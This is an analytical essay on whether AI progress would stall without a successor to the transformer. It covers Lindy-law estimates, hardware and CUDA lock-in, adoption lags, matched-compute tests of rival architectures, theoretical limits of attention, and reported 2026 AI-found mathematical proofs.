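All of these samples require a judgement about which technologies resemble AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed a default in May 2026 for people who would rather treat AI as a complete mystery. It is Lindy's law again, with its t ÷ (t + s) chance that something t years old lasts at least s more. Alexander dates the current trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts another two years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22 per cent. The table sets this beside the two waits that *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates in the same way, and extends all three calculations to twenty years:

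| Event | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance of more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current trend ends | 7 | 2.3 years | 7 years | 26% |
| Successor to the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
| Advance as large as deep learning | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 44% |

Alexander emphasises the short waits, in reply to people who think the need for a new paradigm puts human-level AI safely far off. But the same formula also gives the long waits, so anyone who accepts the short ones has to accept those too. If the first two rows were independent, the chance that the trend ends within two years and that no successor to the transformer then appears for twenty would be about 7 per cent (22 per cent of roughly 30 per cent). They probably aren't independent, since a successor could itself keep the trend going.

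Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how such a rule can arise. Suppose a successor has the same chance k of arriving in every year. If we knew k, the years already spent waiting would tell us nothing about the years to come. But if k could equally well be anything from 0 to some maximum K, the average chance of still waiting after t years is close to

1 ÷ (K × t)

The rule comes from dividing the value for t + s years by the value for t years. It holds even if the transformer doesn't become more durable, because a long wait is evidence that k is small.

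The physicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in 1993 by a different argument, that we are unlikely to be observing a thing at a special moment in its life. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that a randomly chosen thing is as likely to be in the first half of its life as the second, but argues that once we know its age, we have to use whatever else we know about how long such things last. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 pet dogs and, for each of the six oldest, offered to bet Gott $1,000 at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

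The rule can also look silly over very long periods. In his first paper of that title, from 2000, Caves points out that it gives the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, a one-in-ten chance of publishing for another 1,107 years. Ord also advises caution about the extremes, but twenty years is only a little over twice the transformer's age, so the 31 per cent figure doesn't depend on the extremes.

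Caves would allow the rule only for things with no known time scale, and AI has several. The typical wait of 4.5 years in Sood and colleagues' data suggests that the rule is too pessimistic about small improvements, while the typical gap of twenty years between technologies suggests that it is, if anything, too optimistic about large ones.

### More researchers, shorter waits

The rule's largest omission is research effort. It treats every year alike, although far more people worked on AI in 2026 than in 2017. Ord finds that the Lindy effect still holds if the chance of an ending grows as a power of time, but disappears if that chance grows exponentially, as it might if research effort grew exponentially.

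A simple correction is to measure the wait in work instead of years. If each unit of research has the same unknown chance of producing the successor, the same reasoning gives

chance of no successor = past effort ÷ (past effort + future effort)

If research effort has grown by 10 per cent a year since 2017 and continues to do so, the next twenty years will contain about ten times as much research as the past nine. The chance that no successor appears in those twenty years is then about 1 in 11. The table gives the results for other growth rates, each assumed to stay constant from 2017 onward.

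| Yearly change in effort | Median wait, transformer's successor | Over 20 years, transformer's successor | Over 20 years, advance as large as deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | 3.2 years | 2% | 2% |
| +10% | 4.8 years | 9% | 12% |
| None | 9 years | 31% | 44% |
| −10% | None | 64% | 83% |

The first two rows are too optimistic if good ideas get harder to find. Alexander acknowledges this and says that in most fields the two effects roughly cancel, so the time between advances stays about constant. That would bring the estimate back to the third row. Alexander expects AI to do better, partly because AI systems will help search for ideas.

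However, only the effort spent looking for a successor matters here. Total spending on AI could rise every year while that effort shrank, if the money and researchers all went into improving transformers. The last row shows what would happen if the search shrank by 10 per cent a year. All the work still to come would amount to less than two-thirds of the work already done, leaving a 61 per cent chance that a successor never arrived, so the row has no median.

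## Signs of lock-in in today's AI industry and research

The effort the field puts into finding a successor to the transformer depends partly on how closely its chips, software and money are tied to the current approach. The AI industry meets, to some degree, all three of David's conditions for lock-in: parts that have to fit together, returns that increase with use, and investment that is hard to reverse. But much of what people call lock-in in AI is dependence on one chip company, Nvidia, and a laboratory can switch away from Nvidia without changing how its models work.

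### The hardware lottery

The AI researcher Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best idea. An idea that runs fast is easier to test, so more people test and improve it, and chip makers then design their next chips around it. An idea that runs slowly may never be tested properly. Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017 as a better way to recognise objects, run tolerably on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips, because some of their steps are not matrix multiplications. Few people work on them now, and nobody knows how good they could have become.

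Matrix multiplication suits AI chips because it uses each number many times. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that fetching a number from a chip's main memory takes hundreds of times as much energy as calculating with it. When a chip multiplies two N-by-N tables of numbers, it uses each number N times, so larger tables need fewer fetches per calculation. Nvidia's B200 can do about 2.2 million billion operations a second but read only about 8 trillion bytes, so it has to do about 275 operations for every byte it reads to run at full speed.

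A transformer in training easily manages this, because it applies each parameter to thousands of pieces of text at once. When the finished model writes an answer, it produces one piece at a time. With a single user, each two-byte parameter then takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte, and the chip runs at less than half a per cent of its top speed. Serving many users together helps, but each of them also needs a separate cache, a store of numbers about the text so far:

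cache in bytes = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × pieces of text × bytes per number

Heads are copies of the attention operation that work side by side. Meta's Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and 32 heads, with 128 numbers per head. For a text of 131,000 pieces, longer than the model was built for, the cache would take up 68.7 gigabytes, five times as much as the model's parameters. In the later Llama 3 8B, groups of four heads share one set of numbers, which cuts the cache to 17.2 gigabytes. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek compresses the numbers instead, which cuts the cache to roughly a tenth of the original design's size.

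Patel and Singh think hardware drove these changes to attention. The changes are good evidence for David's condition that the parts have to fit together. They also show that the transformer can change a lot without anyone replacing the chips.

Concentrating on one kind of hardware has advantages too. On Computer Architecture Today, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg point out that improvements add up when everyone works on the same platform, and that any problem someone can rewrite as matrix multiplications benefits from decades of work on the software. But they worry that nobody has shown that all of intelligence can be rewritten that way. They propose judging whether hardware is already too specialised by whether it can adapt to new approaches as they appear.

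By that test, Nvidia's chips do better than many of their rivals. The Next Platform's *Only A Few AI Platforms Can Survive* notes that Nvidia's chips can also run scientific simulations, data analysis and graphics, which cloud companies mostly leave out of their own AI chips to save money. Patel and Singh find that custom chips do best when the workload is large and stable, and mention start-ups, including Etched and d-Matrix, that are designing chips for transformers. Switching from Nvidia to such a chip would make a laboratory more dependent on the transformer, even as it reduced its dependence on Nvidia.

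### How dominant Nvidia is

Estimates of Nvidia's share vary widely because they count different things. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips that AI papers mention. It also adds up the data-centre capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted for, where the companies have disclosed it in gigawatts. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the market for AI chips. Koh's *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (2026) gives a lower figure for high-end data-centre chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates the total computing capacity of AI chips. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) takes its figure for China from the market research firm IDC.

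| What the estimate counts | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Mentions of AI chips in research papers, 2026 | 91% |
| World market for AI chips | 80–90% |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips | Just over 60% |
| OpenAI's contracted capacity (10 of 26 gigawatts) | 38% |
| Chinese market, first half of 2026 | 34% |
| Anthropic's contracted capacity (1 of 6 gigawatts) | 17% |

Nvidia's share of the market is probably higher than its share of computing capacity because its chips are expensive. Huxiu puts the price of a high-end chip at about $30,000 and the company's profit margin at 75 per cent, so the chip would cost about $7,500 to make. A rival that matched it at the same cost could charge half as much and still have a 50 per cent margin. This helps explain why about 150 companies are working on more than 200 designs.

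Much of the contracted capacity doesn't exist yet, but Anthropic's dependence on Nvidia has probably fallen further since that count. According to *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026), the American chip maker AMD will deliver the first gigawatt of the two in the first half of 2027 and invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The investment is much like the cheap leases that Liebowitz and Margolis's landowner offered to the first tenants. Meta runs Nvidia's chips, AMD's and its own side by side, partly to avoid lock-in to one supplier, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* by its engineers Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026).

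In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, the kind of outside shock that David says can end a lock-in. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 Chinese chips had more than half of their home market, though Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Koh adds that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. So half of a large market changed suppliers in under four years. However, the Chinese chips run the same kinds of model, so this switch is much easier than replacing the current approach to AI would be.

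### The software barrier

Nvidia's strongest hold on its customers is probably CUDA, its software platform for programming its chips. Koh explains that building products on CUDA ties all of a company's code to Nvidia, so switching is a nuisance even if a rival's chip is cheaper or faster. More users also mean more ready-made code and more engineers who know CUDA, an example of increasing returns.

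AMD's MI355X chip can do about 2.5 million billion operations a second, slightly more than Nvidia's B200, but Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford group, found that immature software kept programs from using much of that performance. According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft stopped buying AMD's AI chips after 2023 because of poor software and unreliable memory, and decided only recently to buy them again.

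AI is now making it much faster to move AI software from one type of chip to another. In *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, Downing (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get one model's prompt processing running on the MI355X, a job that would otherwise have taken up to twelve months. Prompt processing, which means reading the user's text before answering, is the part that suits these chips best because it consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. But SemiAnalysis describes a broader case, in which Anthropic's head of compute used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal software for running models working on AMD hardware.

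Research is harder to move off Nvidia's chips than finished products are. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic already serves customers on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. But Trainium has been less suitable for research, because researchers constantly try new designs and need software that supports a wide range of operations. Trainium's software is improving quickly but is still far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google introduced TorchTPU, software meant to make its TPU chips easier to use.

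An unusual idea is therefore still most likely to be tested first on an Nvidia chip. AI systems that write low-level code could make that test fairer by tuning the new method as carefully as engineers have tuned attention. But they can't change what the chip does well, so a method like capsule networks would still be at a disadvantage.

### What the money is committed to

Companies are spending heavily on current hardware. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments involve Google's TPUs, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

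Little of this money depends specifically on the transformer. The table below gives a rough judgement of what would keep its value if either of two kinds of successor replaced the transformer.

| Investment | New architecture that still uses matrix multiplication | Method that needs a different kind of chip |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | Kept | Mostly kept |
| GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips | Kept | Mostly lost |
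| Chips designed only for transformers | Mostly lost | Lost |
| General software such as CUDA | Kept | Mostly lost |
| Code tuned for attention | Lost | Lost |
| Text collections and training tasks | Mostly kept | Kept if the method learns from data |

The chips also typically last only three to six years, according to Epoch AI, whereas buildings and power connections can last for decades. Epoch AI also estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the capacity is always less than a year old, and only about 3 per cent is more than three years old. While this growth continues, the industry could move most of its capacity to a new kind of chip in a year or two by changing what it buys, if factories could make enough of the new chips.

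In a plateau, companies would probably buy less equipment. Even with no growth, they would still have to replace all their equipment within about six years. But replacing equipment doesn't always end a lock-in. Railways kept the same gauge as they replaced their trains and track, and chip designs could stay locked in too if every new chip had to run the old software.

Coordination should be easier than it was for the railways, since a few companies own most of the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and that Google had the most, mainly in its own TPUs. Google designs its chips, writes their software, owns the data centres and trains the models, so it would collect the gains from changing all of them together, whereas ownership of the British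 coal wagons was divided. The drawback is that a few companies also decide which expensive experiments happen.

Some parts of the supply chain are outside even Google's control. According to The Next Platform, only one company can make and package the most advanced AI chips, and only three supply the fast memory those chips need. Patel and Singh cite a forecast that the memory shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. A new kind of chip that needed neither this manufacturing nor this memory would have an advantage, but one that needed both would have to compete for them with the world's largest companies.

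### How narrow research has become

Concern about narrow AI research is older than ChatGPT. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed the topics of AI papers and found that their diversity had stopped growing. Papers involving companies were more influential than purely academic ones but covered a narrower range of topics. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that needed a lot of data and computation.

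The 2026 count by Air Street Press suggests that researchers' equipment, at least, is still very uniform. It projects about 49,000 mentions of AI chips for the year, about 44,700 of them for Nvidia's. Mentions of AMD nearly doubled but still make up only 1 per cent of the total, and the six start-up chips listed together make up 1.3 per cent. The count has two weaknesses as evidence of lock-in. First, leading laboratories publish less of their best work than they used to, and mentions of Google's TPUs fell by 7 per cent even as the company's importance grew. Second, the count covers chips rather than ideas, and someone testing a replacement for the transformer would most likely use an Nvidia chip too.

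The transformer has also spread into fields that once had their own designs. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) describes how a vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Earlier image networks were built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, and they needed much less data to do well. Seol argues that the field chose the transformer because it suited GPUs, then mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence.

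Criticism of using one design for everything may be too harsh, because a shared design also lets an improvement in one field spread to the others and lets one model handle text, pictures and sound together. But it means fewer people have hands-on experience with other designs.

### What has already changed

Researchers have replaced many parts of the transformer since 2017. The biggest change is probably the mixture-of-experts layer. In an ordinary transformer, every piece of text goes through all the parameters of every layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Mistral's Mixtral model has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each piece of text.

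Seol objects that this isn't real diversity, because the experts all have the same structure. That is a fair point if the goal is to imitate the brain's varied regions, but for lock-in it matters more that laboratories replaced a central part of the design once something better was available.

Some newer models also replace most of their attention layers. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025), three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a method related to Mamba. Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025) uses Mamba in place of most attention layers. Nvidia had little reason to resist this change, since Mamba also runs on its chips.

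Investors are also funding larger departures from today's approach to AI. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks large language models are a dead end. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 and is developing models that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. Unconventional AI raised $475 million in December 2025 to build a new kind of AI computer that calculates using the physical behaviour of its circuits. AMI Labs could use ordinary AI chips, so of the two, only Unconventional AI is trying to replace the hardware.

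Together, these two sums come to less than 0.2 per cent of a year's capital spending on AI. That comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, because most of the spending is for serving customers and early research can be cheap. AlexNet and the original transformer each needed fewer than ten chips. The small budgets would matter more for an approach that works well only at large scale.

### Would laboratories switch within months?

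In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander forecasts a switch to a new kind of model within months, arguing that companies now have the computing power to train one at full size right away. One objection is that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander replies that most of that time went into scaling up.

AI laboratories do have alternatives to their current methods. In May 2025, for example, Google showed Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that starts from random noise and refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it piece by piece. Laboratories also have enough computing power to run serious trials. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and higher spending together multiply the available computation by about 3.75 a year. At that rate, a laboratory that divided its computing power equally among ten candidates would give each one as much as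 the whole laboratory had less than two years earlier.

Past adoption lags are more mixed. This table runs from the first well-known paper on an idea to an early prominent model that used it:

| Idea | Paper | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads that share numbers in groups | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 months |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 9 months |
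| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT, June 2018 | 1 year |
| Attention heads that all share one set of numbers | November 2019 | PaLM, April 2022 | 2 years 5 months |
| Writing out reasoning steps | January 2022 | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | June 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Mixture of experts in large networks | January 2017 | GPT-4 (reportedly), March 2023 | 6 years 2 months |

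The median lag is about two and a half years. The table leaves out ideas that nobody has adopted yet, some of which may be good, so typical lags could be longer. But laboratories were under no pressure to hurry while the existing approach kept improving.

The changes adopted most quickly fitted into existing models and solved a problem developers already had. Mixture of experts took longer, partly because it makes a chip fetch data in irregular patterns, and Patel and Singh note that general-purpose hardware handles these poorly. Learning from human preferences became useful only once language models were good enough to be worth correcting, which supports Alexander's point about scaling.

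Alexander also says that laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. If so, the alternatives will have been tested only at small scale when a plateau begins. Researchers would still have to find out which ones work at full scale and fix the problems that appear only then. The few months Alexander allows are plausible for a new architecture that runs on the same chips and learns from the same data, but past cases suggest that a new way of training would take more like two to five years.

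A successor that needed new chips would take longer still. Designing a chip usually takes two or three years, though Google designed, built and installed its first TPU in 15 months. The makers would then need factory capacity, and programmers would have to write the software, though AI could speed up the programming considerably. Four to six years seems a reasonable guess for the whole process. That is a long time in AI but far short of a twenty-year stall, and it assumes that someone will pay for the chip before the method is shown to work. The reported funding for Unconventional AI shows that a few investors are already willing to do so.

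## Experiments on the transformer's limits and its rivals

A field can be locked in only if something better is within reach. In fair tests so far, the transformer's best rivals have saved a modest amount of computation, and most of them keep some attention layers. But most of those tests used small models, whose results can be misleading.

### Comparing designs at equal compute

In a matched-compute comparison, researchers train two designs on the same data with the same amount of calculation, tune both carefully, and compare the loss. They can express the result as a compute-equivalent gain, f. If the old design reaches some loss with compute C, the new one reaches it with

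C ÷ f(C)

If f is 4, the new design does equally well with a quarter of the compute.

The difficulty is that f can change with C. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017, using models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage widened:

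| Point of comparison | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| Loss of 3.4 (after subtracting the unpredictable part) | 7.9 times |
| Loss of 2.5 | 29 times |
| Compute typical of 2017 | About 77 times |
| Compute typical of 2023, older transformer recipe | 352 times |

The last figure is extrapolated to many thousands of times more compute than the experiments used, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that LSTMs might do better with more tuning, which few people have tried at large scale.

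Small experiments can favour a design that does worse at larger scale. Suppose design A's loss falls by 10 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute and design B's falls by 15 per cent, but B's loss starts 20 per cent higher. B overtakes A only after compute has grown about 1,500-fold. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) calls methods like B "scale-dependent" because their benefit is small or negative at first and grows with training compute.

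Gundlach and colleagues warn that developers may have to commit a lot of compute before they can recognise such a method. But a careful laboratory would test several sizes and compare how quickly each method improves with scale. In the example, one tenfold increase cuts B's disadvantage from 20 to 13 per cent. Developers are most likely to miss a method that shows no such trend until it is very large.

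### How fast methods improve

An earlier study estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimate a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain comes from two scale-dependent changes: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, known as Chinchilla scaling.

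The later refinements tested, such as new ways of encoding word order, reduced the compute needed to train transformers by a roughly constant factor but made little difference to how steeply the loss falls. The switch to the transformer therefore mattered far more than six years of adjustments to it, which is some reason to think another change of architecture could matter as much.

The result also makes algorithmic progress harder to interpret. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to gain 63 per cent in efficiency a year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against ordinary transformers. Part of the measured progress might therefore stop if compute stopped growing.

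*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a less worrying explanation, which is that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale precisely because they were scaling up. With a fixed budget, they might have found more methods that work at that budget. Nobody has tested this, because budgets have kept growing.

For more recent models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

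capability = k × log(compute) + b

where b rises as methods improve. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes. That gave k = 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of four, Llama 3.1 gives twenty, and the full range runs from one (no progress) to fifty. The method also assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a rate of 16 to 60 times per year for catching up with a level that some model has already reached. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a few unusually inefficient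 models, such as Grok 3, drive that result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that "algorithmic progress" is a misnomer, because these gains come from better data as well as better algorithms.

Anthropic's record suggests that methods now matter more than the size of the training run. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability gains in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the best in the world at the time. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without exceeding that figure in any single training run.

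This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who studied pretraining methods up to 2023 and left out reinforcement learning. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So a freeze on compute would probably slow the search for better methods too. But limiting only the size of training runs now looks unlikely to cause a plateau.

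### The current rivals

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a memory of fixed size. In simplified form, the model updates its memory h with each new piece of text x:

h(new) = A × h(old) + B × x

where A controls how much the model keeps and B how much it adds. This keeps long texts cheap, but the model has to compress everything it has read, whereas a transformer can go back to the exact words.

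Nvidia researchers led by Roger Waleffe tested this trade-off in 2024 by training models with 8 billion parameters on the same data. Pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse at copying and at looking up a number in a long phone book. A hybrid with attention in only 4 of its 56 layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks. The table adds the most informative results of 2025. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles.

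| Design | Size | Same training for both? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 hybrid (Nvidia) | 8 billion | Yes | 2.65 points above the transformer, averaged over 12 tasks |
| Kimi Linear, a hybrid (Moonshot AI) | 48 billion, 3 billion active | Yes | 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, against 47.2 with full attention |
| xLSTM, a modern recurrent network | 80 million to 7 billion | Yes | Lower loss than transformers for the same compute |
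| LLaDA, a diffusion model | 8 billion | No | 65.9 on MMLU, against 65.4 for Llama 3 8B |
| Tiny Recursive Model (Samsung) | 7 million | No, trained only on puzzles | 45% on ARC-AGI-1, 8% on ARC-AGI-2 |

Moonshot AI also measured Kimi Linear's compute-equivalent gain over full attention at about 1.16, which is about a month of progress at a rate of sixfold a year. Its larger benefit is speed, as it can generate text up to six times faster when the text is a million tokens long. The xLSTM result is more surprising because it reverses the outcome for the old LSTM. However, xLSTM's own developers ran the comparison, and their largest model was small, at 7 billion parameters.

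Another Chinese company, MiniMax, built a hybrid model of 456 billion parameters in which most layers used a form of attention that needs less computation, then returned to full attention for its next model in October 2025. The company explained that hybrids had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks but were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale. A laboratory may therefore have a good technical reason to stick with the transformer.

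Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once, can be very fast. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a blog essay on possible successors to the transformer, gives a speed of 1,479 tokens a second for Google's Gemini Diffusion. LLaDA, another diffusion model, has an impressive score for a model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, but the two used different data, so the architecture may not be the reason. In a matched comparison of smaller models in 2024, a diffusion model needed about 16 times as much compute as an ordinary language model to reach the same loss.

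Diffusion models' disadvantage can disappear when text is scarce. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found in 2025 that ordinary models gain little from training on the same text more than about four times, while diffusion models keep improving for up to about a hundred passes. With enough compute and too little data, the diffusion models performed better. If the supply of text became the main limit on AI, the field might already have a partial solution that runs on its existing chips.

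The Tiny Recursive Model is the most radical of these designs. It uses a very small network to revise its answer repeatedly, and it beat several language models thousands of times its size on those puzzles. But it can't do anything else, and a month later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

The same essay cites a survey of the ten best models on each major benchmark, which found that all of them used the transformer. This is weak evidence about the potential of rival architectures, because they get far less funding. The matched comparisons are better evidence, and the large ones favour combining attention with a mechanism that needs less compute, as laboratories are already doing.

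### What the proofs rule out

*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* claims that mathematicians have proved the transformer has a ceiling. The theorems are real, but they don't establish a ceiling on capability.

The transformer's best-known limit concerns speed. In 2022 Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved that the time needed to compute attention grows essentially with the square of the text's length, if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true. This unproved hypothesis is, roughly, that no method for solving general logic puzzles is much faster than trying every combination. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed that an algorithm can closely approximate attention in nearly linear time if the numbers in the calculation stay small enough. If the numbers are larger and the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can do this much faster than in quadratic time.

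Exact attention must therefore use a lot of computation on long texts, but the theorem doesn't limit what a model can work out from a text it has enough computing power to process. The theorem also doesn't apply to designs that compute something other than attention.

Such a design also has a limit. Alman and Hantao Yu proved, under closely related assumptions, that a transformer can do some tasks that are impossible for any model whose running time grows substantially more slowly than the square of the input length. One example is finding the two most similar documents in a large collection. This may be the best theoretical reason to expect hybrids, as the essay concludes.

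Other theorems limit what a transformer can compute in one pass. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed, again assuming a standard conjecture, that a transformer's fixed number of layers prevents it from solving some problems that need many steps in sequence, such as tracking a long series of swaps among five objects. The limit largely disappears if the model writes out its intermediate steps, because each pass can then build on the last. Mamba has the same one-pass limit, so switching to it would not remove the problem.

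The essay also cites a proof by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that a language model must sometimes make things up if its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Such a model will state falsehoods at a rate close to the fraction of certain arbitrary facts that appear only once in that text. The theorem applies to any architecture trained that way, but not to a model that has learned to say it doesn't know, or that looks the fact up.

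### Can a system trained to imitate people surpass them?

There is also a more general argument for a plateau at human level. A language model learns by predicting what people write, so a perfect one would write exactly as people do. More compute would bring it closer to human performance but never beyond it.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give a version of this with numbers. They use a scaling law of the form

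loss = 1070 × compute^(−0.155) + 1.7

where 1.7 is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the remaining gap, so the gains keep shrinking as the model approaches the distribution of human text. They say they are unsure whether this holds for models that learn from reinforcement learning or synthetic data.

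The argument is incomplete even for pure prediction, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that someone can multiply primes together to get a large number, then write down that number followed by its prime factors, but a model would have to factor the number to predict them.

A model can also combine the knowledge of many people and avoid their individual mistakes. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a transformer only on chess games by players rated up to 1000, and it played at about 1500. Different players make different mistakes, so choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote. But when the training games included players rated up to 1500, the model did not surpass them. So a system can surpass the people it imitates, but this experiment gives no reason to think it can get very far beyond them.

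Reinforcement learning on checkable answers removes the need for human examples, because a program can score the model's own attempts. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, 500 attempts have a 99.3 per cent chance of including a success, whether or not any person could have solved the problem. After training, the model can sometimes solve harder problems, and the process can repeat.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training. According to 凤凰网, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them, with a loss of 0.876, yet it scores 137, below o1 and o3.

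One objection is that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already had. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the original versions solved more problems when given enough attempts. If the original model would succeed only once in a billion attempts, training has practically no successes to reinforce.

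That makes better prediction important as well. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. OpenAI measures prediction by the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. This means the typical probability given to the correct text rose from about 40 to 47 per cent. The mathematics presumably needed both a better predictor and training on checkable answers.

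### The mathematics of 2026

The results in mathematics refute the strict form of the imitation argument. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture along with hundreds of other results, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction was completely new.

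On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but recalled that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

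No person had written either proof, so the models had nothing to copy. They may have recombined human ideas, but most human mathematics does that too. Because mathematics doesn't require observation, the proofs don't show whether AI can form new concepts from raw observation, the ability at issue in Genewein and colleagues' abstraction barrier.

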